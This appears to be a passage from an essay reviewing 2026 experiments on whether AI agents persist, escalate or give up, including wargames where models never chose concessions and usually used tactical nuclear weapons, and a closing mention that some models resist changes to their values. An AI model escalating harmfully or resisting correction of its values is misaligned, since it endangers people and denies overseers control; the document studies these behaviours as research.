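Models may also abandon a losing option in a single written exercise but persist with it when they have to make many decisions in a row. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which players fill nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. The offers keep changing, and a player who switches to another animal loses the contents of the current net, but switching is sometimes still the better choice. A persistence score of 0 means the player switches at the best time, and a positive score means the player holds on too long.

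| Player | Average persistence score | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 36.7 |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | −1.7 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each of those. GPT-5 also persisted longer than people did. The models that people might expect to be most rational were therefore among the slowest to switch, although switching meant losing only part of a net.

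*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), which mostly tested small models, found a similar problem in agents that kept consulting a source that didn't help them. Telling the agents how many actions they had left made them stop and answer, but usually only on the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit from eight actions to sixteen, the agents used about twice as many and were no more successful. They had already judged the source useless, but they stopped only because they ran out of actions. An empire run this way would keep fighting a hopeless war until it no longer could.

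Some agents give up early. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared the words two unnamed models used when they failed computer-security tasks. One often wrote phrases such as "officially give up", while the other used neutral terms such as "exit" and "restart". The emotional wording is weak evidence of anything like weariness, because a model trained on human writing will have learned how people describe giving up. The tasks were also difficult from the start, so the models were not reacting to increasing difficulty.

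### Do groups of agents split?

Andrew Mack argued that long wars divide the people in power, so it matters whether AI systems working together would disagree about continuing. Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini exchange three rounds of messages before deciding how to invest. The pair escalated in 46 percent of trials when one copy was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99 percent when they decided as equals. The same model had cut its losses when it decided alone, so discussion seems to have removed doubts that might have led it to withdraw.

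Two copies of one model are a poor stand-in for a cabinet, since they have the same training and no rival careers or parties. Bose came closer to testing dissent by adapting a famous conformity experiment. Five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and then the model answered. With a plain prompt, three open models each followed the majority at most about 1 percent of the time. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B did so in 83 percent of trials. Adding a sentence to that prompt describing the model as cooperative and fond of group harmony raised this to 97 percent.

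Bose's question had an obvious right answer, but whether to give up a territory is a matter of judgement. The results suggest that AI systems could disagree with a majority, but that whoever wrote their instructions could make disagreement rare. Rulers who wanted to avoid a split like the one in Lisbon in 1974 would have good reason to write such instructions.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. Random accidents sometimes made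 an action more violent than the model had intended.

The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, which no model chose, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which models chose 45 times, about 7 percent of their moves. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's chosen action.

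In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". British ministers gave much the same reason for keeping colonies in the early 1950s. Payne suggests that the models may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation, or that training makes escalation easier to learn than surrender.

The game's design is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. In some scenarios, backing down could make allies defect or bring down the regime, and one prompt warned that the opportunity might not come again. In the earlier rule's terms, L was very high from the first turn. A game ended when one side knocked out the other or when time ran out, in which case the side in the stronger position won. A leader could not win by getting out of an expensive war, the way de Gaulle arguably did in Algeria.

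The tournament gives a little evidence on how resolve changes under pressure. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. The closest any model came to giving up was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply as time ran out and won six of eight games. Approaching defeat made it fight harder, which is the opposite of war-weariness, though the deadline had changed rather than the cost of fighting.

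According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues had also found in an earlier wargame study, from 2024, that several models tended to escalate, and Lamparth and colleagues found that same year that models were significantly more aggressive than human security experts in a wargame of a crisis between the United States and China.

### Prompts, losses and time

Small changes in a prompt can reverse these results, as the deadlines and the sentence about group harmony did. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which used another nuclear game, found that several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. An AI ruler would face real decisions, so its behavior might be closer to the refusals than to how the models played the game.

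The models also had nothing of their own to lose. Reports of a lost division or a dead patient did not reduce their computing power or make their other work harder. Models that kept fishing for crabs too long or refused to surrender an imaginary province might behave differently if persisting used up something they needed.

The simulated fund also compressed time. Its thirty steps represented seven and a half years, about as long as the Algerian war, but an agent could finish them in a few hours. Political attrition took years partly because people had to bury relatives, pay taxes and vote before their discontent reached a government.

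Finally, most of these agents got their goals from a paragraph of instructions. A future AI controller might get its goals from training instead, or have a design quite unlike today's language models. Goals acquired in training might be more stable than the ones in these experiments. Arike and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to such goals, and cite evidence that some models already try to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to.

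A better test of weariness would keep the instructions and messages constant for weeks and raise only the amount of resources, needed for its other goals, that the agent lost by continuing. It would also repeat the same loss early and late in the run. An agent that quit whenever the loss passed a fixed level would only be calculating. If it accepted a loss in the first week but refused the same loss in the tenth, with the same chance of success, it would be showing something like war-weariness.
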